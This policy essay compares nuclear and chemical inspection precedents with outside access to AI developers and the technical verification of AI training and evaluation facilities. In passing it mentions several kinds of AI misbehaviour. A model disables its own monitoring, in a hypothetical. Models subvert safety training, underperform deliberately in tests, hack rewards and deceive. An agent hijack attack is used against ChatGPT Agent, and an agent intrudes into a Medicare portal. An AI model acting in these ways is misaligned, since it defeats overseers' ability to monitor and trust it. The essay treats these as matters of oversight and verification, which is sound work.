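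Most inspections take place without dispute. In 2024 the IAEA carried out some 3,000 checks covering 190 states. It reached conclusions for 175 of them, according to the United Nations (2025). Most of the other 15 were probably countries with almost no nuclear material, whose outdated agreements give the agency too little information. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023.

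These figures include some fairly intrusive visits. In 2018 the IAEA used complementary access, its short-notice right of entry, 183 times, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Before the pandemic, the OPCW made 241 inspections of chemical industry sites a year, and it has verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile its members declared. The torture subcommittee had made more than 80 visits by early 2023, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Australia’s credibility on human rights at risk as UN terminates visit*. The subcommittee had suspended about one in twenty.

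The totals make inspection look more reliable than it is in difficult cases. The IAEA does much of its work in countries such as Japan and Canada, which have big nuclear industries and little reason to refuse. Inspectors matter most in a country that is hiding something, and such a country can pass every routine visit to its declared sites. Still, the routine visits show that states will accept frequent inspections of a valuable industry for decades when this brings them nuclear trade or reassures their neighbours.

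### What a refusal tells other states

A refusal can suggest guilt, but it does not prove it. North Korea refused access to the waste sites and later built nuclear weapons, and Iraq had things to hide when it obstructed inspectors in the early 1990s. By 2002 Iraq had no stockpiles left, but its long record of deception made its denials hard to believe.

A refusal is weaker evidence of guilt if innocent states would often refuse too, so it matters whether a state has a respectable reason to say no. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance that a state has a secret weapons programme, and that guilty states would refuse a certain inspection 80 percent of the time. If innocent states would refuse 40 percent of the time, a refusal raises the chance of guilt to about 33 percent. If they would refuse only 4 percent of the time, it raises the chance to about 83 percent.

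Even an innocent state has reason to refuse inspection if inspectors spy on it or if it is bombed. Rules that protect secrets remove some of these reasons, which makes any remaining refusal more suspicious. For example, an AI developer's fear that its model weights will be stolen would be a much weaker excuse if inspectors could not copy anything.

A refusal also rarely reveals what other states most need to know. North Korea's refusal in 1993 suggested that it had hidden plutonium, but not how much, and Iran's has left the world unsure where its uranium is. Governments have had to rely on satellites and intelligence instead, which work better for finding missile silos than for finding warheads or canisters of uranium.

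Delay also does lasting damage. Even if Iran admitted inspectors now, the inspectors would have to account for more than a year in which nobody monitored the uranium. To prevent a similar gap in an AI agent's logs, a duty to preserve them would need to apply as soon as inspectors asked for access, even if the developer or its government contested the request.

### Which costs changed behaviour

Force or the threat of it had the clearest immediate effect. Iraq admitted inspectors in 2002 because it feared an invasion, after more than a decade of sanctions had failed to win full cooperation. The invasion went ahead anyway, and other governments may have concluded that cooperating would not protect them. Bombing had the opposite effect to the threat of invasion. Iraq shut inspectors out after the strikes of December 1998, and Iran suspended cooperation after those of June 2025.

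Rewards produced a longer delay. The 1994 deal with North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years and kept inspectors at Yongbyon, though they never gained access to the waste sites. The freeze ended after the oil shipments provided under the deal stopped. Analysts still dispute whether the deal succeeded, because North Korea secretly pursued uranium enrichment while it was in force, but North Korea would almost certainly have made more plutonium without the deal.

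Formal criticism has a poor record against governments already determined to resist. Iran removed cameras after one IAEA Board resolution and ended the Cairo agreement after another. North Korea expelled inspectors after the Security Council criticised a missile launch. The IAEA still had reason to speak out, because the Board has a duty to report non-compliance and ignoring it would make refusal less risky for other governments. Public criticism seems to have worked better on Azerbaijan and Ukraine, which let the torture subcommittee finish its visits within seven and four months respectively. They probably had less to lose by giving way, and both cared about their standing in Europe.

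China gave American inspectors access to its audit firms when its companies faced removal from US stock exchanges. The threat had a deadline, concerned something China valued, and would end if China complied. Iran was less sure that complying would bring relief from sanctions, because the United States had restored them in 2018 while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal. Governments have little reason to admit inspectors if they expect to be punished either way.

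These cases are too few to support a general rule about what follows a refusal, and each government faced several pressures at once. Governments also choose when to refuse, and they tend to do it when they think they can withstand the consequences. Most states that would have faced the worst consequences never refused, so the publicized cases probably understate how well penalties deter.

### Whether powerful states paid less

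Russia lost access to American missile bases and treaty data when it suspended New START, but the Security Council could not have punished it, because Russia has a veto. Russia was already under heavy sanctions over Ukraine, so it is hard to tell whether the suspension had any further consequences. Iraq had far less protection and endured years of sanctions, repeated bombing and finally an invasion, although its own invasion of Kuwait accounts for much of that treatment.

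North Korea and Iran lie somewhere in between. Neither has a veto, but both have had help from governments that do. China resisted sanctions on North Korea in the 1990s, and Russia and China now shield Iran from new UN measures. They have also joined Iran in a statement saying that inspections cannot fully resume until attacks and threats against it stop, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*. Despite this support, Iran has been bombed twice.

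Australia and Rwanda faced almost no consequences beyond some bad publicity, though one is rich and the other poor. The subcommittee could do no more to either of them, so comparing them reveals little about whether power protects a state that refuses inspectors. In the weapons cases, having a permanent member of the Security Council as a patron seems to have mattered at least as much as a state's own strength, but four states are far too few to separate the two effects.

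## Outside access to AI developers today

Outside assessors were working inside American AI companies in late 2026 because the companies had invited them. A company that ended this access would break at most a contract, whereas Iran and North Korea broke legal obligations when they shut inspectors out. However, the EU can now demand access to models sold there, and Illinois will require audits from 2028.

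### From testing models to working inside companies

Until recently, outside access mostly meant testing a model around the time of its release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two new security flaws and at first thought they were useless to attackers because of OpenAI's other defences. It then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents. This attack worked about half the time and could let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

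Tests like this can improve a product, but they reveal little about how a company trains its models or uses them internally. They also tend to start from the company's own account of its safety. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. An assessor who only checks claims can miss problems that those claims don't cover.

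The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 increased the pressure for deeper access. OpenAI gave the outside investigators two days on site and later invited them back twice. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who would work in the laboratories with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

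On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it. It is harder to justify for a finding about the company's own conduct, where it mainly protects the company's reputation.

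In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what assessors could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In a report carried by NDTV, a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that information the companies regard as intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, details of how a company rewards a model during training could be valuable to a competitor, and could also be the best evidence of whether the training taught the model to deceive people.

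### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given laptops, office space and access to its internal systems to six employees of METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The six have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

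Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture get special protection, but news reports differ on what that protection is. NDTV describes all three as off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says Anthropic can have them removed from METR's reports, and mentions only "certain" details of the architecture. The difference is important because METR could still consider redacted facts when reaching its conclusions, but not facts it never saw.

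Anthropic has an understandable reason to protect each category, but the exception for privileged material could matter a lot after an accident. American companies often have their lawyers direct the investigation of a security breach, partly so that the findings will be privileged if somebody sues. If Anthropic did this after a serious incident, METR might see the agent's logs but not the company's own analysis of what went wrong.

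METR does not need Anthropic's approval to publish, and the company cannot veto its findings on risks, incidents or safety practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

These terms meet at least some of METR's requests. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

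Few other assessors have such good terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

- At the lowest tier, assessors carry out narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- Assessors in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may dispute publicly.
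- The top tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR was the only assessor in this tier when Anthropic announced the system.

Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether a finding from the lowest tier went unpublished because it was unimportant or because the company blocked it. Anthropic is also working on an agreement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held talks with others, including Hugging Face.

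Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who argued that the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic. He said that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, while six people at an AI company will struggle even to read the documents they are allowed to see. He still called the access "a real step". Unlike METR, bank examiners work for a public authority, and the bank cannot end their examination.

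In October and November, METR published reviews of the misalignment and automated research sections of Anthropic's August risk report, according to METR's list of its posts. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that the November review, which dealt with Anthropic's use of AI to speed up the development of new models, prompted calls for regulation. Both reviews examined Anthropic's own report, so they don't show what METR would publish about a problem that Anthropic had not disclosed.

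### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each agreement has its own subject and terms.

Apollo Research, a group that started in London, is studying whether models try to undermine their own safety training or the controls on them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will work within OpenAI for four months. They will ask whether training encourages such subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

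To answer these questions, Apollo can see relevant code, training data and records of training runs, including the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. It can also query versions of a model saved partway through training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That could show when an unwanted behaviour first appeared, which testing the finished model cannot show. But Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has promised not to do so just because the information is unfavourable.

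METR's agreement with OpenAI covers much less than its agreement with Anthropic. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its actions). It sets its own priorities within that run and can examine samples of the saved models, of their behaviour in training and tests, and of OpenAI's monitoring records. The two sides had not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment, which would cover the monitoring system itself.

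Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms of access in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, the nonprofit's staff will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing it properly). They can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can request more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

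Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was internal, so a rule like this would have kept an assessor's findings about it from the public. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report and can also hear Transluce's complaints about access and redactions. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027, with access to more models.

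Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish some of them. This work is useful, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit.

The table compares the five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who pays for what | Who chooses | What is closed | Who can publish | Who can end it |
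|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic provides laptops and offices | Anthropic chose METR | Customer data, privileged material, model architecture (possibly only to the public) | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Either side, in practice |
| OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI provides tools and computing power | OpenAI chose Apollo and selects the staff it can interview | Anything outside the agreed models, periods and questions | Apollo, subject to redactions and a rule on interviews | Either side, in practice; otherwise ends after four months |
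| OpenAI and METR | OpenAI provides agreed resources | OpenAI chose METR, which sets priorities within the agreed run | Other training runs, in the first assessment | METR, under OpenAI's disclosure rules | Either side, in practice |
| OpenAI and Transluce | No fee; OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace | OpenAI approves each Transluce team member | Anything OpenAI has not approved | Transluce, except on internal models and subject to redactions | Either side, in practice; otherwise ends after six weeks |
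| OpenAI and Goodfire | Goodfire brings its own software platform | OpenAI chose Goodfire | Unclear; Goodfire expects "deep access" | Goodfire, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Either side, in practice |

In practice, a company can close an assessor's accounts and take back its laptops whatever the contract says. The assessor might then have a claim for breach of contract, but a lawsuit would take far longer than a six-week assessment. Publicity is probably the stronger protection, because a company that ended METR's access halfway through an investigation would face pressure to explain why.

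### What employees may tell an assessor

Apollo's agreement allows it to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information, which the agreement calls attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model disabled its own monitoring in August and that managers ignored the warning. Apollo could look for the incident in the records it is allowed to see. If August is outside the agreed period, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the incident. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal but not the engineer's account.

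The rule has some merit. An employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a formal statement commits the company to an answer that others can check later. But the company also decides whether an embarrassing account becomes usable evidence, and it learns what its staff have been saying. If only a few people knew about an incident, the company might easily guess who had talked.

OpenAI also controls the list of people Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest additions. If an employee who is not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help outside researchers discover what they have missed. She also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work.

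OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

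### Dismissals, money and broken promises

Employees may also worry about losing their jobs. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to the Substack writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. He argues that the dismissals, whether or not they were justified, could discourage others from speaking to assessors.

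He seems right about that. An employee deciding whether to answer a question may not know exactly what the three had shared, but will know that they lost their jobs. A company could reduce the problem by stating in writing what staff may tell assessors and promising not to punish them for it. Anthropic's encouragement to its staff is a step towards this, though it is weaker than legal protection.

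All three former employees regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside assessors negotiate over small improvements in access. He said he asked his colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

The critics have the stronger argument on this point. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) notes that METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have. It also objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. Some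 variation is reasonable, since a study of training needs different records from a study of safety tests, but differing terms make the results hard to compare.

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots as a first step but pointed out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI has therefore agreed to several evaluations but not to an audit. If OpenAI's rules required staff to stop a training run after certain warnings, Apollo might find such a warning in the company's records, but nobody would have the job of checking whether the staff stopped.

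The assessors' finances and business ties raise further doubts. Transluce takes no fee for the pilot, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it needs OpenAI's goodwill for the larger assessment planned for 2027. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on training meant to stop models from scheming, and will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages a similar problem. That experience should help Apollo find faults, but it may also have some stake in the earlier methods working. Goodfire's position is the most awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

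OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, and its general rules include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. These measures deal with individuals but do little about the company's control over who assesses it. OpenAI chooses the assessors and might choose others next year if it dislikes their findings.

The dispute over access continued into December. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. The report may refer to the restrictions Apollo disclosed in November rather than new ones.

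Narrow access can still produce useful findings. In October, METR published the results of an earlier exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. But finding a fault takes less access than showing that a system is safe. Apollo has the harder job because it has to assess, for example, the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Even if it finds no attempts in the records OpenAI has selected, other records could contain evidence of them.

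### The White House Accord

OpenAI linked its November agreements to a promise it had made to the US government. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

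The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that hired a weak auditor, or none, would violate the accord but not the law. The Illinois act at least regulates the auditor's independence and access.

The promise could gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can treat a misleading public statement that would matter to customers as a deceptive business practice. It has used this power against technology companies that broke their privacy promises. An AI company that advertised independent audits it had never commissioned could face a similar case. But the commission would have to decide to bring the case, and a foreign government could not force it to.

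According to ITPro, OpenAI said its pilots support its commitment under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Apollo's work on detecting subversion fits that description, as would METR's planned assessment of the monitoring system if it goes ahead.

### When the host government steps in

These contracts also depend on the American government not interfering. The UK AI Security Institute has strong technical staff and years of cooperation with American developers, but no statutory power to demand access to a model. It had tested models by agreement, but was unable to get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The White House reportedly asked that American testing come first.

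If that report is right, the US government needed only a request that the company was willing to follow, not a new law or a treaty breach, to interrupt the British institute's work. Anthropic has good reason to listen to the government that regulates it, while Britain could object but had no agreed procedure for challenging the decision. The United States might reasonably want to examine a powerful new model before even a friendly foreign agency does, but a delay can defeat the purpose of pre-release testing if the company releases the model in the meantime.

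In May 2026, the European Commission was negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos and could not yet compel the company to grant it.

Washington also intervened more directly in June 2026, when US government action suspended Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model. The legal basis of such an action matters as much to foreign assessors as the suspension itself. A company can decline an informal request, and a condition in a government contract binds only a company that wants the contract. But a company that let assessors in despite a statutory order against it could face penalties.

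Among statutes, export control law is the most likely to affect a foreign inspector. US rules treat showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, even inside the United States, as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Permanent US residents are exempt, and the rule does not cover published information, but much of what an inspector would want to see is unpublished. The Commerce Department can also notify a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. A British official could therefore need the US government's permission to read a developer's code in San Francisco, even if the developer had agreed.

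## What inspectors of AI training and evaluation facilities would have to check

An inspector with permission from both the company and its government would check different things depending on what the site is for. At a training facility, where thousands of specialised chips build a model, the inspector would check that the company's declared chips exist and that its declared training runs account for the work the chips did. At an evaluation facility, where staff or contractors test a model, the inspector would check that they ran the tests as reported and that the model could not reach outside systems during the tests.

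*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Are the company's declarations true? Do its declared models, data and code comply with the rules? Did its known data centres do any undeclared work? Does anyone have a hidden data centre? It is a RAND working paper without formal peer review, but its main warning is hard to dispute. The system is only about as good as its weakest check, because a company or state that wants to cheat will pick the check it is most likely to beat.

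### Counting the chips

Suppose a company declares that a building holds 100,000 AI chips. The evidence is a register of serial numbers, the purchase records and the chips themselves. Inspectors could look for a random sample of the chips on the register instead of all of them. If 1 percent were missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip.

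Inspectors might not need to travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video walkthroughs as relatively established. In these, an auditor remotely directs a live tour of the data centre. A newer idea is to ask the owner at short notice to send back particular chips, which would be difficult if the owner had already sold them to a smuggler.

Somebody could copy a serial number onto a dummy chip, so it would be better to have the chip sign a message with a secret key stored inside it. Nvidia's H100 chips have such keys, but it is unclear how well the chips protect them, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Anyone who extracted a key could make another device pass as the original chip.

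A count is also accurate only on the day of the visit. To keep it accurate, inspectors could install their own cameras, put seals on the server racks, and watch the exits, much as American inspectors once watched the factory gate at Votkinsk. Baker and colleagues also suggest borrowing design verification from nuclear inspection. Inspectors would compare the building with its plans, preferably during construction, to check that it has no hidden room for undeclared chips.

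Hidden sites are the hardest part of the count. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but that its catalogue of large data centres, which relies on public sources, covers only 15 percent of the chips. Satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Inspectors inside a suspect building could more easily identify a data centre by its racks and cooling equipment, but they would first have to know which buildings to enter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter, in case someone has secretly converted one into a data centre.

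Most researchers prefer to follow chips from the factory. Very few plants make them, so a new chip is much easier to track than an old one that has already changed owners.

### Accounting for what the chips did

The company next claims that its chips spent the past few months on certain training runs and on serving customers. The basic evidence is a workload record. For a training run, this would include the code, data, settings, and snapshots of the model's weights saved during training. Inspectors could then compare the record with physical measurements that would be harder for the company to fake.

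Power is the simplest measurement. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, explain that inspectors could convert a data centre's energy use into a rough estimate of its computation. If the chips used much more power than the declared work required, or the work took suspiciously long, inspectors would have reason to question the company. But the estimate is coarse, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that a determined state could slow a training run by 20 percent to make it look like ordinary use of a finished model.

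One proposal is to let inspectors read the code once while they record the power and network patterns of approved work. Afterwards, the inspectors would monitor only those patterns and ask to see the code again if the patterns changed. This is less intrusive than permanent access to the code, though *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that people or AI models could disguise forbidden work so that classification software mislabels it.

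Network traffic is more informative, because chips in a large training run constantly exchange data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) builds on proposals to use equipment outside the chips to record what enters and leaves a cluster, so that inspectors need not trust the chips. A company could also restrict the traffic by dividing its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still answer customers' text questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. This would work only until somebody learned to train well over slow connections, which researchers are working on for commercial reasons.

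Inspectors can also repeat part of the training. They pick two consecutive snapshots at random, run the declared code on the declared data starting from the earlier one, and check whether the result is close to the later one. If it is, the company probably did that part of the training as it said. But a company might be able to construct snapshots that pass this test without having done the training, so inspectors need further tests for forgeries.

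Those tests can take longer than the training. In experiments on models with 300,000 parameters, *SciCheck* (2026) found that repeating ten segments of training took 0.38 seconds for one type of model, while retraining it from scratch took 24.8 seconds. Full verification took 51.6 seconds because it included training a reference model. Frontier models are probably more than a million times larger, and developers would not train one twice for an inspection.

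In principle, cryptography can spare inspectors from repeating a calculation. The company's computer produces a mathematical proof that it did the calculation correctly, and the inspector checks the proof almost instantly. But *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that, for a model with 7 billion parameters, producing the proof took 249 to 341 times as long as the calculation itself. These figures rest on one or two runs each, but even a tenfold improvement would leave the method far too slow for a whole training run.

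Finally, inspectors can interview staff. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. Getting that many people to tell the same lie is hard, particularly when inspectors can check their answers against the records. However, a state could limit a secret project to a few trusted staff, and projects will need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

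### How much a quarterly visit could miss

Suppose each chip completes 4×10¹⁴ useful operations (FLOP) per second, roughly what an H100 achieves at 40 percent of its peak speed. A site with 100,000 chips then completes 4×10¹⁹ per second. It would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in the Illinois act, in about 29 days, and 10²⁵, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 3 days.

The table shows how the time changes with the number of chips and the threshold.

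| Chips | Days to reach 10²⁵ | Days to reach 10²⁶ | Days to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5.8 | 58 | 579 |
| 100,000 | 2.9 | 29 | 289 |
| 200,000 | 1.4 | 14 | 145 |

Twice as many chips, or chips that are twice as fast, halve the time. A threshold ten times higher multiplies it by ten.

If inspectors came every three months, the company could complete three 10²⁶ runs between visits, each taking about a month. A surprise visit on a random day in those three months would have about a one in three chance of falling during a single 10²⁶ run, and about a 3 percent chance for a 10²⁵ run. Even if the visit fell during a run, the inspectors would see only racks of busy chips. Quarterly visits alone would make more sense with a threshold of 10²⁷, because at least three of them would fall during any run that large on 100,000 chips.

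For the lower thresholds, inspectors need records or continuous monitoring to cover the time between visits, and the accuracy they need also depends on the threshold. The site can complete about 3.1×10²⁶ operations in a quarter. A secret run of 10²⁶ operations would use almost a third of that capacity, so a power meter with a 10 percent error should still detect it. The same meter would miss a run of 10²⁵ operations, which would use only about 3 percent. A run of that size is equivalent to about 3,200 chips running all quarter, which is near the bottom of the range Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to cover.

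Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, which makes the accounting harder. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a company that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips did 1.5×10²⁵. At that ratio, our site could declare 2.1×10²⁶ operations in a quarter, claim the other 10²⁶ were repetition, and use them for a secret run. Re-running samples of the declared work would help inspectors see how much the code really repeats.

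The calculation also assumes that a run stays at one site. A company could split it among several smaller sites, so inspectors would have to add up the computation across all of them.

### Evaluation facilities

Inspectors of an evaluation facility would first check the company's claim that it tested a certain model and got certain results. The evidence is the test questions, the model's answers, the settings and the scoring code. Inspectors could watch the tests, or repeat a sample of them on computers that both they and the company trust.

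Inspectors would also need to know that the company tested the same model it uses. Software can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the model's weights and code. If the fingerprint from the test matches the one from the working system, the two models are the same. But companies often adjust a model between outside testing and release, which changes the fingerprint for innocent reasons. A tamper-resistant log of every change would let inspectors judge whether the adjustments mattered. For a model already on sale, they could repeat the tests on the public version and compare the results.

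An honestly run test can still miss some of a model's abilities, because the testers may not know how to bring them out or the model may deliberately underperform. Scher and Thiergart say it may be impossible to prove that testers have brought out the full abilities of a sufficiently advanced model. An inspector could therefore confirm that a company ran its test honestly and still be unable to say whether the model is dangerous.

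After the break-ins of 2026, isolation is probably the most urgent thing to check. Most of the research on verification is about limiting large training runs, so it is of little use here. Baker and colleagues don't try to cover companies' general cybersecurity, though they think network monitors and staff reports could help.

Inspectors could use ordinary security testing methods for most of the work of checking that a test environment is isolated. They could trace the cables and wireless connections, read the firewall settings and their change history, and look for working passwords left on the test machines. They could also run a harmless program inside the environment that tries to contact the internet. These checks are all possible today. To learn whether the environment was also isolated before the inspection, they would need traffic logs from a recorder outside it, where the model under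 test could not alter them.

Contractors' sites would be easy to overlook. A few dozen to a few hundred chips are enough to run a large model efficiently, so a contractor's test lab uses too little power to stand out and far fewer chips than compute accounting is meant to detect. Inspectors would have to start with the developer's list of everybody who can use the model and compare it with contracts, payments and login records. They would then need a right to visit the contractors' sites. If a contractor worked in another country, inspectors would also have to ask that country's government for access.

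### Which methods are ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long each method would take to develop. They assumed throughout their report that governments strongly want an agreement to work.

| Method | What it would show | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical count | The declared chips are present | Under 1 year |
| Records of training runs | What the company says the chips did | Under 1 year |
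| Staff interviews | Whether people's accounts match the records | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The groups cannot efficiently train a large model together | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of entrances and exits | No chips have left or arrived secretly | Under 2 years |
| Power and network patterns, after a look at the code | The work has not changed since the inspectors read the code | Under 2 years |
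| Matching fingerprints of models | The company tested the model it uses | 1–4 years |
| Re-running samples in a trusted data centre | A declared run took place | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors attached to AI chips | What each chip is doing, or whether it has permission | 2–5 years |

Two years later, the simple methods are still the ones to rely on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level, designed to catch active deception, is not yet feasible.

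Experts disagree widely about whether the more advanced hardware is feasible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Some of this disagreement probably arises because experts assume different adversaries. An intelligence agency with physical access to a device might soon defeat it, even if it would stop a company from cheating. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until much more research is done, while interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin with little preparation.

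Governments that wanted inspections soon could make up for some of the missing technology by giving inspectors more access. An inspector who can read the code doesn't need a device to infer what it does. But code is among the things that companies and governments least want foreigners to read, so a treaty that is technically possible today may be harder to agree on than one that relies on future equipment.

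### How this differs from uranium and nerve agents

A nuclear inspector can wipe a surface and find particles of enriched uranium long after somebody has moved the rest, and a chemical inspector can find traces of a nerve agent in soil. AI training leaves no such residue. It uses electricity and produces heat, but so does any other heavy computing, and an illegal training run looks much like a legal one from outside. Inspectors may also be able to find diverted uranium later because it still exists, whereas they can measure a chip's past use only if it was metered or recorded at the time.

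Unlike uranium, model weights can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. Inspectors could watch a company delete a dangerous model and have no way of knowing whether another copy existed.

The rules are also less clear. A laboratory can usually identify a chemical, which is either on the convention's schedules or not. Whether a model is "capable of helping to build a weapon" depends on the choice of test, the testers' skill and the threshold used. A limit on computation is easier to check but is only a rough guide to danger, and Baker and colleagues treat the choice of good technical rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

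Even a good rule may become outdated as AI development changes. The computation used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, while better methods let developers achieve the same capabilities with less computation. New START's inspectors could count warheads in much the same way throughout the treaty's inspections, but an AI inspectorate might have to revise its thresholds and methods every year. If every change needed the consent of all the parties, those thresholds and methods would soon be out of date.

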